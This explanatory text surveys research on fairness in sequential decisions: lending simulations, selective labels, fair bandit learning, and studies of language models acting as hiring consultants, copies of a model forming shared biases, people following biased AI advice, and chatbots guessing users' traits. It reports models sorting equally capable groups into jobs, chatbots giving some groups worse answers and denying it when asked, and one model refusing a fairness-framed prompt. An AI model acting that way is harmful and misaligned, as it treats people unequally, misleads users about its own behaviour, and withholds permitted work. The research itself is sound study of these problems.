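Without a rule, the bank lends to 80% of the majority and only to the top band of the minority. Demographic parity forces it to equalise these rates. Because the majority is nine times as large, the bank loses less by raising the minority's rate to 80% than by turning away good customers from the majority. Most borrowers in the minority's fourth band then default. Equal opportunity requires the bank to lend to the same share of future repayers in both groups, which is 90% in the majority. The minority has 50 future repayers on average, and 45 of them are in the top three bands, so the bank lends only to those bands.

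The majority's average score rises by 42 points in all four cases, so the gap between the groups widens whatever the bank does. It widens least when the bank lends to 40% of the minority, which costs it little more than 1% of its profit. Liu and colleagues suggest aiming for this point directly, by raising the disadvantaged group's scores as far as possible within a limit on lost profit. To do so, a bank would need to know fairly accurately how loans affect scores.

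They also simulated the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing white and Black borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity had about the same effect on their scores as profit maximisation. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank needed a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it lent less to everyone. Neither rule caused active harm in that case.

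Liu and colleagues found settings in which demographic parity harmed the disadvantaged group and equal opportunity helped it, and others in which the reverse happened. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if a profit-maximising bank already lends to a larger share of the people who would repay in that group than in the other.

### A group whose scores are too low

The minority in the example really was less likely to repay. Liu and colleagues also considered a bank that systematically underestimates one group's scores, and so believes in a false trait. They proved that such a bank lends to fewer of the group's members than it would with correct scores, both when it maximises profit and when it follows demographic parity. The same holds under equal opportunity if the errors meet a further condition. Fairness rules therefore help in more cases when scores are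 too low, because they counteract the underestimation.

Suppose the minority in the example is actually just like the majority, with a 90% chance of repayment in each of the top four bands and a 40% chance in the bottom band. The bank still believes the old figures and makes the same loans as before.

| Rule | Share of minority given loans | Score change if the bank is right | Score change if its estimates are too low |
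|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 20% | +10.5 | +10.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 60% | +11.3 | +31.5 |
| Demographic parity | 80% | −9.8 | +42 |

Demographic parity has gone from the worst of the three to the best, although the bank had the same information and made the same decisions. The bank could tell from repayments whether its estimates were too low. If they were, about 18 of the 20 people in the fourth band would repay, when the bank expected 4. A bank that learns from its results would quickly see the mistake and could go on lending to them profitably after the rule ended. These borrowers were good risks all along, unlike workers who start to train only after a hiring quota gives them a reason to.

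Without a fairness rule, the bank lends only to the top band, where 90% repay, just as it expected. Because it never lends to the other bands, it gets no repayment records that could contradict its belief about them. If the bank's estimates are right, however, demographic parity leads to 16 defaults in the fourth band alone, and the minority looks like a worse risk in next year's records than before. Liu and colleagues' model covers only one round and does not include learning, so it cannot show how quickly either process would develop.

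### Cut-offs learned from granted loans

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens when a bank learns only from the loans it grants. Researchers call this partial feedback *selective labels*, where the "label" is whether someone repaid.

In one simulation, a new bank knows applicants' credit scores but not how scores relate to repayment. It needs 70% of its loans to be repaid. It first lends only to applicants above a high cut-off score, fits a curve to the results, and then lends to everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above 70%. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the resulting decisions were practically useless, however much data the bank collected. Nearly all high scorers repay, so the bank learns little from their records about the score at which the chance of repayment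 falls below 70%. The resulting policies still satisfied demographic parity, so they would have passed an audit that checked only for equal lending rates across groups.

Starting with a lower cut-off gave nearly optimal decisions in this example, but it doesn't solve the general problem. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that if the first rule refuses some people worth lending to, at least one of the rules that look best on the bank's own records will keep refusing them. The records contain nothing about these people and so provide no evidence against refusing them.

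Retraining the model each year may not help either. If a bank's first cut-off is too strict, and each update has only a 1% chance of approving anyone the previous rule would have refused, there is at least a 90% chance that the bank will still have the wrong rule after ten updates. This result applies to learning methods that change only when they have made an error on their training data. If everyone who gets a loan repays it, such a method makes no errors and never changes its cut-off.

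A fixed cut-off can stay wrong indefinitely, but a bank using other methods can correct it. For example, a bank that fits a smooth curve can extend it below the cut-off and may lower the cut-off as a result, as the bank with credit scores sometimes did.

### Lending at random below the cut-off

The solution that Kilbertus and colleagues propose is to give every applicant at least some chance of a loan. One version approves everyone whom the model rates at or above the cut-off. Someone at a distance d below it gets a loan with probability

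1 / (1 + eᵈ)

The chance of approval is almost 50% just below the cut-off, 27% at a distance of 1, 12% at 2 and only 2% at 4, so most of the extra loans go to people the bank nearly approved anyway. When the bank updates its policy, it reweights the results as in the correction for patrols, so a loan granted with a 12% chance counts about eight times. Instead of choosing at random, a bank could also approve every hundredth applicant below the cut-off.

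A small number of loans to applicants a lender would normally reject can be enough to reveal that its estimate is wrong. Suppose a bank turns away 1,000 similar applicants a year because it thinks 60% of them would repay, when the true figure is 80%. It gains 0.3 units on each repaid loan and loses 0.7 on each default, so it breaks even at 70%. If it lends to 50 of these applicants at random, about 40 will repay, give or take 3, instead of the 30 it expected. Lending to all 1,000 would earn it about 100 units a year. If its estimate of 60% had been correct, the experiment would have cost it only 5 units.

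Kilbertus and colleagues tested their policies in two artificial populations, where exploring policies, which included some random lending, found better cut-offs than policies without it. They also used records of defendants in Florida, with release in place of a loan and re-arrest in place of default. The fixed rule did slightly better at first, but by the middle of the 200-step run, the exploring policies had produced more total value. The exploring policies also released the two racial groups at more similar rates. The researchers had to treat the Florida records as the whole truth, although earlier decisions had probably shaped them. In one of the artificial populations, however, higher profit went with a larger gap between the groups.

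Random lending also affects the borrowers. With the gains and losses in Liu and colleagues' example, someone just below the bank's 80% cut-off gains on average from a loan, so only the bank expects to lose by lending to them. But someone with a 50% chance of repaying loses 37.5 points on average, so the bank learns at the borrower's expense. This is a good reason to explore mostly near the cut-off, even though the bank knows least about people far below it.

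Two people with identical applications may also get different answers. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that this could break anti-discrimination laws in some circumstances, and that customers may find it unfair even where it is legal. The problem is more serious in criminal justice, where Kilbertus and colleagues say deciding releases by a coin flip would be unethical.

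### The same rule over many years

*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes simulations in which D'Amour and colleagues extended Liu and colleagues' lending model to many rounds. In these simulations, a bank could satisfy equal opportunity in every round without satisfying it overall.

Suppose each group has 100 future repayers in the first year, and the bank lends to half of them. By the second year, the majority has 300 future repayers because its scores have risen, while the minority still has 100. The bank now lends to 90% of them in both groups. Over the two years, it has lent to 320 of the majority's 400 future repayers, or 80%, but to only 140 of the minority's 200, or 70%. The gap arises because a larger share of the majority's future repayers applied in the second year, when loans were easier to get. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of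 the data disappears or reverses in the combined data. The example complicates the one-round results but does not overturn them. An auditor would have to decide whether the yearly or the combined figures matter more.

Whether a fairness rule helps or harms can also depend on how people respond to it. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* quotes a paper from the NeurIPS 2020 machine learning conference that found the same rule could have opposite effects in different settings. A favourable decision can give people a "leg-up" that makes them better qualified next time. It can also cause a "lack of motivation" if people no longer need to improve to be accepted, much as in Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium. According to the paper, the rule helps only when the leg-up effect is stronger, and otherwise a lender should combine it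 with measures that maintain people's motivation.

*Performative prediction* occurs when a prediction changes the outcome it is about. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) treats the delayed effects that Liu and colleagues studied as one such case. When a bank estimates that an applicant is unlikely to repay, it refuses the loan, and the applicant can't raise their score by repaying it. If the bank predicts that the applicant's score will still be low next year, its refusal helps make that prediction come true. A false belief about a group's ability to repay can therefore seem to be confirmed by low scores that the bank's refusals helped cause.

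People may also stop applying. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate applicants who can give up after repeated unjust refusals, or after seeing what happens to others like them. Lending to random applicants cannot correct a bank's belief about people who no longer apply, so the bank would have to seek them out. The simulation used artificial data and does not show how often real applicants drop out for these reasons.

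### Fairness inside the learning algorithm

Demographic parity and equal opportunity restrict the decisions of a bank that already has estimates. A fairness rule can instead restrict how the bank forms and uses those estimates. In *Fairness in Learning*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) proposed such a rule for bandit problems, like the hiring problem that Komiyama and Noda studied. The rule forbids the learner from ever favouring a worse applicant over a better one, even while it is still unsure which is better.

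This rule requires a learner to treat two options equally until it has good evidence that one is better. Suppose 80% of one group would repay and 70% of another. By a rough calculation, the bank would need to make about 280 loans to each group before the 95% margins of error stopped overlapping and it could favour one group. If the gap were 5 points, it would need nearly 1,100 loans to each. The rule would have kept the nurse from abandoning the surgical ward after a single broken promise. It also forbids the learner from acting on a stereotype it started with, since a prior belief is not evidence about the options.

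The rule also prevents some useful exploration, such as when a UCB algorithm favours a little-known option that turns out to be worse. Joseph and colleagues proved that fair learning can be considerably slower than ordinary learning. When payoffs depend linearly on applicants' characteristics, the slowdown stays manageable as the number of characteristics grows. For some more complicated relationships, it can grow exponentially.

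In reinforcement learning more generally, an action also affects what the learner can do later. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the rule to this setting, so that the learner may not favour an action over one that would bring a higher long-term reward. The best policy already satisfies this rule, so the rule hinders the learner only while it is still finding that policy. They proved that any algorithm that follows the rule exactly may need a time exponential in the number of situations it can face, even to get reasonably close to the best policy.

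A simple case shows where such numbers come from. Suppose a learner reaches a reward only by choosing correctly between two actions in each of 20 situations in a row. Until it has seen the reward, it has no evidence for favouring either action, so the rule requires it to choose at random, and it reaches the reward about once in a million attempts. An approximate version of the rule avoids this problem, and Jabbari and colleagues give an algorithm for it whose learning time grows much more slowly.

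These rules protect people from false beliefs that more data would correct, but they offer less protection when acting on a belief has made it true. If a bank's past refusals have left a group with fewer savings and a lower chance of repaying, the group really is a worse option by the bank's measure, and the learner may favour the other group once it has enough evidence.

### What newer methods assume about refused applicants

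More recent methods try to control the long-term effects of decisions directly. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that lets its user limit the chance of getting a model with unfair long-term effects. Given enough data and some mild assumptions, the algorithm will find a fair model if one exists. According to the 2024 survey, it estimates long-term effects from what happened after earlier decisions, so it needs a record of those outcomes.

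*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) proposes "qualification gain parity", which means that the average gain in qualifications over time should be the same for every group. If credit scores measure qualification, the worked example's bank without a fairness rule fails this standard, because the majority gained 42 points and the minority 10.5. But the standard compares only gains, so two groups that start far apart can satisfy it and stay far apart. It also needs a measure of qualification that is free of prejudice.

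Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that earlier work on long-term fairness mostly assumed that the learner could see everyone's true label. In lending, that would mean knowing whether each refused applicant would have repaid. Equal opportunity compares the share of future repayers in each group who get loans. Among people who received loans, that share is 100% in both groups, so the measured gap is always zero and can't reveal unfairness.

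Another option is to predict the missing outcomes, but errors in the predictions then distort the gap. If a bank compares how many people in two groups are able to repay,

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ × e₁ − r₀ × e₀)

where r is the share of a group that the bank refuses and e is the average error in its predictions for those people. Suppose 70% of both groups would repay. The bank refuses 20% of group 1 and predicts their repayment correctly on average. It refuses 60% of group 0 and predicts a repayment rate 20 percentage points too low for them. Group 0 then appears 12 points less able to repay, although there is no difference. The more of the group the bank refuses, the more its false belief affects the measurement.

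Valdrighi and colleagues' method, SELLF, estimates the prediction error from borrowers who resemble the refused applicants. It also rewards policies that do not separate borrowers too sharply from refused applicants. They tested it in a simulated lending market where scores ran from 1 to 10, rising by one after a repayment and falling by one after a default. The table shows the average gap in equal opportunity and the bank's profit, minus the 1,000 units each bank started with.

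| Method | Information about refused applicants | Gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard algorithm with no fairness goal | None | 0.38 | 625 |
| POCAR, an earlier long-term fairness method | None | 0.37 | 627 |
| ELBERT, another earlier method | None | 0.30 | 630 |
| POCAR with access to the truth | Who would have repaid | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | Predictions | 0.03 | 246 |

The earlier methods hardly improved on an algorithm that ignored fairness, because they measured the gap only among borrowers, where they detected none. SELLF nearly removed the gap without data on who would have repaid, and earned more than the version of POCAR that had this data. But it cost the bank about 60% of its profit. The full rewards, 1,246 against 1,625, make this loss look much smaller because they include the starting money. In a simulation of school admissions, neither SELLF nor POCAR with access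 to the true outcomes reached the fairness target.

SELLF requires what Valdrighi and colleagues call *overlap*, which means that any kind of applicant the bank might refuse must have had some chance of acceptance under one of its earlier policies. This is essentially Kilbertus and colleagues' requirement to give everyone a chance. Small violations may be tolerable, since a variant that refused everyone with less than a 25% chance of approval still kept the gap at 0.05 in the lending market. But if a bank has never lent to some part of a group, it has no similar borrowers it can use to estimate its error. The method also assumes that the relation between people's characteristics and their ability to repay stays the same.

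Lee and colleagues compared several ways of exploring in simulated lending over ten quarters. Choosing uncertain applicants at random, favouring those most likely to repay, and concentrating on those with the least certain predictions all gave similar results. Another method did better when the repayment data were biased. It added the gains and losses on actual loans to those the bank's model predicted for people it refused. This method made lending more equal with little or no loss of profit.

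That result needs confirmation. The bank's own model makes the predictions for refused applicants, so a false belief about a group would also affect those predictions. The simulated bank also started with an unusual advantage because it knew the true outcome for every applicant in the first quarter. Finally, the paper gives two contradictory formulas for the value of a refusal. Its definition counts refusing an applicant who would have repaid as a loss, but its training formula counts it as a gain.

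A lender could have a complete record of who repays and still not know what to believe about a group. Lee and colleagues give the example of discrimination in the job market, which could lower women's incomes and so make them a greater credit risk than men. Even a bank that lent to everyone would find this difference, but it would not be evidence that women were less responsible with money. Lee and colleagues argue that someone still has to decide which existing inequalities a lender should accept and which it should try to correct.

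## Language models acting as hiring consultants

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can learn faster than a bank's scoring system, which learns when its owner retrains it on new records. Each of the model's answers depends on everything already in the conversation, including the results of its earlier decisions. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what such models learn about groups of people when the models fill a series of jobs and see how each hire turns out. The study was part of the session *Oral 3C LLM Social Impact & Interpretability* at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2026. The results below come from the paper's January 2026 version.

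The models played the Toma City hiring game that Bai, Griffiths and Fiske had given to people, with the same four groups, four kinds of job and 90% chance of success for every candidate. An opening message described the model's role as the mayor's consultant and the reward of one point for each good hire. Each game had 40 jobs to fill, ten of each kind. Wu and colleagues ran the game 30 times for each model and prompt style.

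The models learned from these rewards without any retraining. The numbers inside a model that determine its answers, which training would change, stayed fixed, and only the text of the conversation grew. This is still reinforcement learning in the broad sense that applies to the nurse, because the models' choices, like hers, changed with the outcomes they saw. But a model that starts a new conversation has no record of the old one, so it loses anything it learned about Tufas. Wu and colleagues are more concerned about systems that keep a memory between tasks and make decisions with little human oversight.

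### The stratification index

Wu and colleagues wanted to know how far each model sorted the groups into different kinds of work, which they call stratification. Their index starts from entropy, a measure of how evenly a group's hires are spread:

entropy = sum of share × log₂(1/share) over the four kinds of job

stratification index = 2 − average entropy of the groups

Entropy is 2 if a group's hires are spread evenly over the four kinds of job, and 0 if they are all in one kind. The index therefore runs from 0 for no sorting to 2 for complete sorting.

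Suppose a model hires ten Tufas, seven for one kind of job and one for each of the other three. The share of 0.7 adds 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7), or 0.36, to the entropy, and the three shares of 0.1 add 0.33 each. The total is 1.36, so the index for this group is 2 − 1.36, or 0.64.

| One group's ten hires, by kind of job | Index |
|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.03 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.64 |
| 7, 2, 1, 0 | 0.84 |
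| 8, 2, 0, 0 | 1.28 |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 1.53 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 |

The index measures how unevenly a group is spread across kinds of job, so it can miss the exclusion of other groups from work altogether. If a model recommended a Tufa for all 40 openings, Tufas would score 0 because they would hold ten jobs of each kind, even though nobody else would have a job. The index also counts only hires, so a high score shows that a model treated the groups differently but not what it would say about them.

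| Who did the hiring | Average index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning aloud | 0.89 |
| Leading models on average | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because ten random hires rarely spread evenly. Measured from that baseline, the leading models sorted the groups about twice as strongly as people did. A model would score about 1.83 if it gave each group its own kind of job in all but one or two of 40 hires.

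Newer and larger models sorted more than older and smaller ones in every family that Wu and colleagues tested. When both answered directly, Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, which puts the older model at or below the level of random assignment. The researchers suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results. If a Tufa succeeds as a doctor, a capable model is more likely to pick a Tufa when it next fills a teaching job, so it can be misled by results that a weaker model might ignore.

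Common tests of bias would not reveal this. Models that did better on BBQ, a benchmark of single questions about familiar stereotypes, tended to sort the groups more in the hiring game. The study included no models released after 2025, so it cannot show whether the trend continued in 2026.

### Bias that the models did not inherit

Language models learn many stereotypes from human writing, so Wu and colleagues checked whether the models already associated the invented names with certain jobs. If they did, the same group would get the same kind of job each time the game restarted. They compared each group's jobs across runs on a scale from 0, for the same pattern every time, to 1, for no overlap. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47. A model might hire Tufas as doctors in one run and as janitors in the next, which suggests that each pairing came from early results in that run.

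The researchers also ran the game with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates and with jobs stereotypically associated with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again sorted candidates strongly by group, with indices from 1.21 to 1.52. But variation between runs was only 0.14 to 0.30, because the models mostly repeated familiar stereotypes.

Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 fit the explanation less well. If a model gave each group one kind of job and chose the pairings at random, two runs would give a group the same kind of job a quarter of the time, and variation would average 0.75. Both models came close to complete sorting, but o3's variation was 0.48 and Claude's was 0.30 when it answered directly. They seem to have repeated some pairings across runs more often than chance would produce.

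A further check suggests that some models may have started with weak leanings. Wu and colleagues asked five models to fill single vacancies with no earlier results to go on, and combined 400 such choices for each model and style of prompt. The indices ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, and Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly, had the highest. Because random assignment scores 0.25, the researchers concluded that the models had no initial associations. But that figure is for 40 hires, and the effect of chance shrinks as the number of hires grows. By a rough calculation, random assignment would score about 0.02 over 400 hires.

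Even a weak leaning can affect the outcome, because it influences which group gets the first chance at a job, and nine in ten first chances succeed. But most of the sorting came from what happened in the game, since Claude's index rose from 0.23 without experience to 1.79 with it.

The effect also appeared in two variations that involved neither points nor hiring. In one, the models placed refugees from four small ethnic groups in Canadian cities, and in the other they assigned conscripts to military camps. The average indices were 1.13 and 1.26, respectively. GPT-4o and Gemini also sorted strongly, with indices of 1.11 and 1.42, when they worked as agents that alternated between reasoning and using a hiring tool.

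### Reasoning, randomness and harder jobs

Asking a model to reason aloud before it answers often improves its decisions. In the hiring game, this reduced sorting in most of the leading models, but many of the reductions were small enough to be due to chance. Sorting by Qwen 2.5 72B fell to about the human level, but every model still sorted far more than random assignment would.

Another possible remedy is to raise the *temperature*, which makes a model's choice of words more random. Wu and colleagues raised it to 1.5 for four models that answered directly. Only Qwen's index fell by a statistically significant amount, to 0.91. When models reasoned aloud at this temperature, their output became gibberish after seven to ten rounds.

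Raising the temperature has little effect on a confident model. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives Tufas a 99% chance of the next doctor's job and divides the rest equally between the other groups. At 1.5, Tufas would still have a 94% chance. The added randomness is also poorly targeted, because it depends on how strongly the model favors a group, whereas exploration in Thompson sampling and UCB depends on how little evidence there is about the others.

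As with people, lowering every candidate's chance of success from 90% to 10% had a larger effect, especially when the models wrote out their reasoning. Llama 4 Maverick's index was 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 when it wrote out its reasoning. But only two combinations of model and prompt, GPT-4o answering directly and Claude Sonnet 4 writing out its reasoning, scored below random assignment.

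Some real jobs are easier. The researchers asked GPT-4o what share of the population could succeed in each job and used its answers, which ranged from 6% to 87%, as the success rates. Under these rates, GPT-4o's index rose again, to 0.60 with reasoning and 0.82 without.

### More facts and appeals to fairness

An employer usually knows more about an applicant than a group name. Wu and colleagues therefore added personal details to the refugee task.

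| Details added | Average fall in the index |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
| Hair colour | 0.25 |
| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Hair colour and tattoo shape | 0.42 |

The researchers conclude that relevant facts help more than irrelevant ones. That holds for the two pairs of details, but tattoo shape alone helped as much as age. Gemini and Claude still had indices of around 0.7 with the better information.

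A drop in sorting by ethnicity does not show that a model has fewer false beliefs. The researchers drew each candidate's age and education at random, and as they describe the task, neither affected success. A model that stopped attributing its results to ethnicity may have started attributing them to education, and the index would not have detected the new mistake. In a real placement service, age and education might help predict success, in which case the shift would be an improvement.

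Wu and colleagues tried three appeals to fairness. They added "Try to be fair in your decisions" to the instructions, described Toma City as a place that values diversity, and described the model as an assistant that values equality and fairness. Each sometimes reduced sorting, but none worked reliably across models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to respond when given the third appeal.

### A bonus for variety

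The most effective remedy changed what the models were supposed to achieve. The mayor now paid a bonus for each hire, on top of the point for success:

bonus = 1 / (1 + earlier hires from that group for that kind of job)

This bonus had spread people's hiring more evenly in the original game, and it worked better on the models. Nearly all of them scored below both random assignment and people offered the same bonus; the exception, Gemini, remained biased. A model can score below random assignment by giving the groups turns, which spreads the jobs more evenly than chance does.

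The bonus is large compared with the points available from good hires. Filling ten openings of one kind from a single group earns 2.9 bonus points, while spreading them as evenly as possible across groups earns 6.7. Over all 40 openings, an even spread earns about 15 extra points, and successful hires earn about 36. A model that estimated a 50% success rate for an untried group should still choose it over a group with one earlier hire and a 90% success rate, because the expected totals are 1.5 and 1.4 points.

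The bonus can therefore change hiring without changing any belief. A model that rotates among the groups to earn the bonus collects evidence about all of them, which might correct a false belief, but Wu and colleagues did not ask the models for their opinions after these games. If the bonus ended, the models might keep hiring evenly or return to the groups they had favoured.

In a version where each group really was best at one kind of job, Wu and colleagues found that the bonus lowered the rate of successful hires. Suppose, for example, that for each kind of job one group succeeds 90% of the time and the others 85, 80 and 75%. Always hiring the best group would give 36 successes in 40 hires, and an even spread would give 33. The 15 points for variety outweigh the three lost successes, so a model that maximised its total would still spread its hires evenly if it knew exactly which group was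 best for each job. The researchers acknowledge that an employer may not know in advance whether the bonus is appropriate.

### Whether the models could find real differences

When all groups are equally good, hires succeed just as often with the sorting as without it, so the sorting alone isn't evidence that a model explores too little to do its job well. Wu and colleagues tested for this with success rates of 90, 85, 80 and 75%, arranged so that each group was best at a different kind of job. After 40 hires, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was most likely to succeed at a given job. The models named the best group 26.3% of the time and the worst group 23.3% of the time. Random guessing would pick each group 25% of the time.

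But 40 hires are too few for anyone to do much better. Each kind of job comes up ten times, which allows two or three trials per group. By a rough calculation, a consultant who gave each group two trials and remembered every result would name the best group about 31% of the time. The longer test is more informative because its 80 hires allow five trials per group. The same consultant would then be right about 39% of the time, but the models were right only 26.2% of the time. They did not benefit from the extra rounds, even though they had been told about them.

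### Training language models to explore

Reinforcement learning can also change the model itself by training it further on tasks that reward good choices. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes language models explore more, using Google's Gemma 2 models on bandit problems.

Before this training, the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, produced correct written reasoning 87% of the time. But in 58% of those cases, it then picked the best-looking option among those it had already tried, when another option was the right choice. This may help explain why reasoning aloud had so little effect in the hiring game.

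Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on their own written reasoning, rewarding reasoning that led to good results. Afterwards, both lost less reward through poor choices, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried more of the available options. The training also weakened, but did not remove, *frequency bias*, the tendency to repeat whatever action appears most often in the conversation. In a hiring conversation, this bias would favour whichever group already had the most jobs, regardless of its results.

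These experiments did not include social groups, so it is unclear whether the improvement would carry over to hiring. There is also reason to doubt that it would prevent sorting, because this training teaches a model to explore when doing so eventually increases its reward, and exploring never does that when all four groups succeed 90% of the time. The variety bonus works because it rewards an even spread.

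The distinction may also explain an apparent conflict about reasoning models. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) tested models on Little Alchemy 2, a game where players combine elements to discover new ones. Most models explored less well than people, except OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Its successor, o3, had the highest index that Wu and colleagues reported. The object of Little Alchemy is to discover something new, whereas in Toma City a new group offers no better prospects than the one a model already favours.

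### Shared leanings in populations of models

Different runs of the hiring game mostly produced different favourites, so the errors would partly cancel across many separate conversations. They may not cancel when models interact with each other. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), 24 copies of the same model played a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen copies each picked a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each copy could see its last five interactions and was not told about the wider population. The whole population still settled on one letter.

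No letter was better than another, but repeated experiments produced some letters more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference on their first move. Ashery and colleagues traced the reason in Llama 3.1 70B, using only the letters Q and M. With no history, the model chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with an even chance. It chose M 48.7% of the time after one interaction and 56.3% after two, the latter far more than chance would explain.

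The preference came from how the model handled mixed experience. A copy nearly always kept its letter after a match and changed it after a mismatch. Copies that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters were swapped, copies chose Q only 45% of the time, whereas an impartial model would have chosen it 85% of the time. M therefore appeared in more matches, which led more copies to use it, until it took over.

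Ashery and colleagues describe the models as individually unbiased, which is true of their first move. But each copy still responds unevenly to mixed histories, and testing a single copy with various histories would detect this. Their result shows that testing a model only with a blank history can miss a bias that appears once it has experience. The single-vacancy check in the hiring study has the same weakness.

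Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied choices somewhat closer to prejudice than choices between letters. They used eleven pairs of words, many of them socially loaded, such as "man" and "woman". To simulate large populations, they recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then had simulated agents choose words with those probabilities. Interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed a model's initial preference, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. The four models had nearly identical initial preferences between "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

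Group size also affected which word the agents settled on. Llama on its own was more likely to choose "straight" than "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In small groups, early chance can lead the agents to agree on either word. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

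An agent that says "gay" in this game is trying to match its partner's word, so the choice isn't evidence of how it would treat gay people. The experiments are relevant to hiring because copies of one model, unlike the independent learners in Toma City, share the same leanings, which can outweigh chance in a large population. If many employers used interacting copies of the same model, they could therefore end up with the same arbitrary preference, though nobody has shown this with hiring decisions.

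### People who follow biased advice

Employers often have a person make the final decision. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. To test how well such review works, the university's researchers ran a study with 528 people in the United States.

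Participants read a job description and five résumés, and picked three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, to disguise the purpose of the study. Names and details such as membership of an Asian student union indicated race. Participants had no advice in the first of four rounds, then saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased in the others. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves to control the amount of bias, and based the moderate level on their earlier measurements of real models.

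With no advice or neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With moderately biased advice, they favoured whichever group the AI favoured. When the bias was severe, they followed the recommendations about 90% of the time. Observers in the sharing game had also picked up a preference from a computer, even though they believed its choices were random.

The four main candidates were equally good, so reviewers couldn't spot a mistake from the résumés. The study shows that human review may fail when a model has sorted equally capable groups, but not that people would reject a clearly stronger applicant on a biased recommendation. If the model also learns from the results of these hires, a reviewer who accepts most of its choices will add little evidence about the people it passes over.

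Bias fell by 13% when participants began with an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone links groups with good or bad words. The researchers suggest employers could include such tests in training. Lead author Kyra Wilson also sees promise in correcting the models, since people given unbiased advice made unbiased choices.

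## Chatbots that infer who their user is

Language models judged imaginary candidates in the hiring game, but a chatbot can also make guesses about the person it is talking to. It may guess a user's race, age or gender from a first name, a dialect or a hobby, even if the user has mentioned none of these traits. It may then adapt its answers to that guess, which researchers call *implicit personalisation*. Users may welcome this when it makes an answer fit their culture better, but it can also give some groups worse answers.

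*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) cites research in which chatbots gave longer and more detailed answers to users they took to be men than to those they took to be women. Chatbots' answers also varied with the user's dialect, and their recommendations of neighbourhoods and colleges were a worse match for where users really live and study when the users were Black than when they were white. When researchers asked the models about this, the models' answers did not acknowledge it. The paper therefore looks for guesses about users inside the models as well as in their answers.

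### Reading the guess inside the model

The study tested three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on 14,000 conversations built from templates. A simulated user said hello, with or without saying which group they belonged to, and then asked for advice in six rounds. The questions mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some of these were neutral, such as bread, and others fitted a stereotype, such as miso soup for Asian people or beer for men. The 13 groups covered age, gender, race and socio-economic status.

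At four points in each conversation, the researchers inserted the words "I think the race of this user is" (or age, gender or status) and examined the model's state at that moment. One measure was *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word. If "Asian" has the lowest surprisal of the four races, it is the model's most likely next word among them. The other measure was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside the model. For each group, it calculates

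score = w · h

where h is the list of numbers that make up the model's internal state, w is a list of weights for that group, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The group with the highest score is the probe's reading. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained the probes on the users' introductions, where they knew what the user had said, and included a "no information" class for users who had said nothing about themselves.

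When users did not state their race, the probe classified Gemma's state as "Asian" 7.4% of the time after neutral topics and 98.8% of the time after stereotypically Asian topics. For Llama, the rate rose from zero to 24.6%. Stereotypes about women, men, teenagers and Hispanic people also had significant effects on both models, while OLMo was less affected.

The probes learned from introductions that named a group outright, so they may partly detect that the conversation is about Asian food rather than what the model believes about the user. Gemma's readings also became more random in long neutral conversations, which makes its very high figure harder to interpret. The models' answers are therefore an important check on the probe readings.

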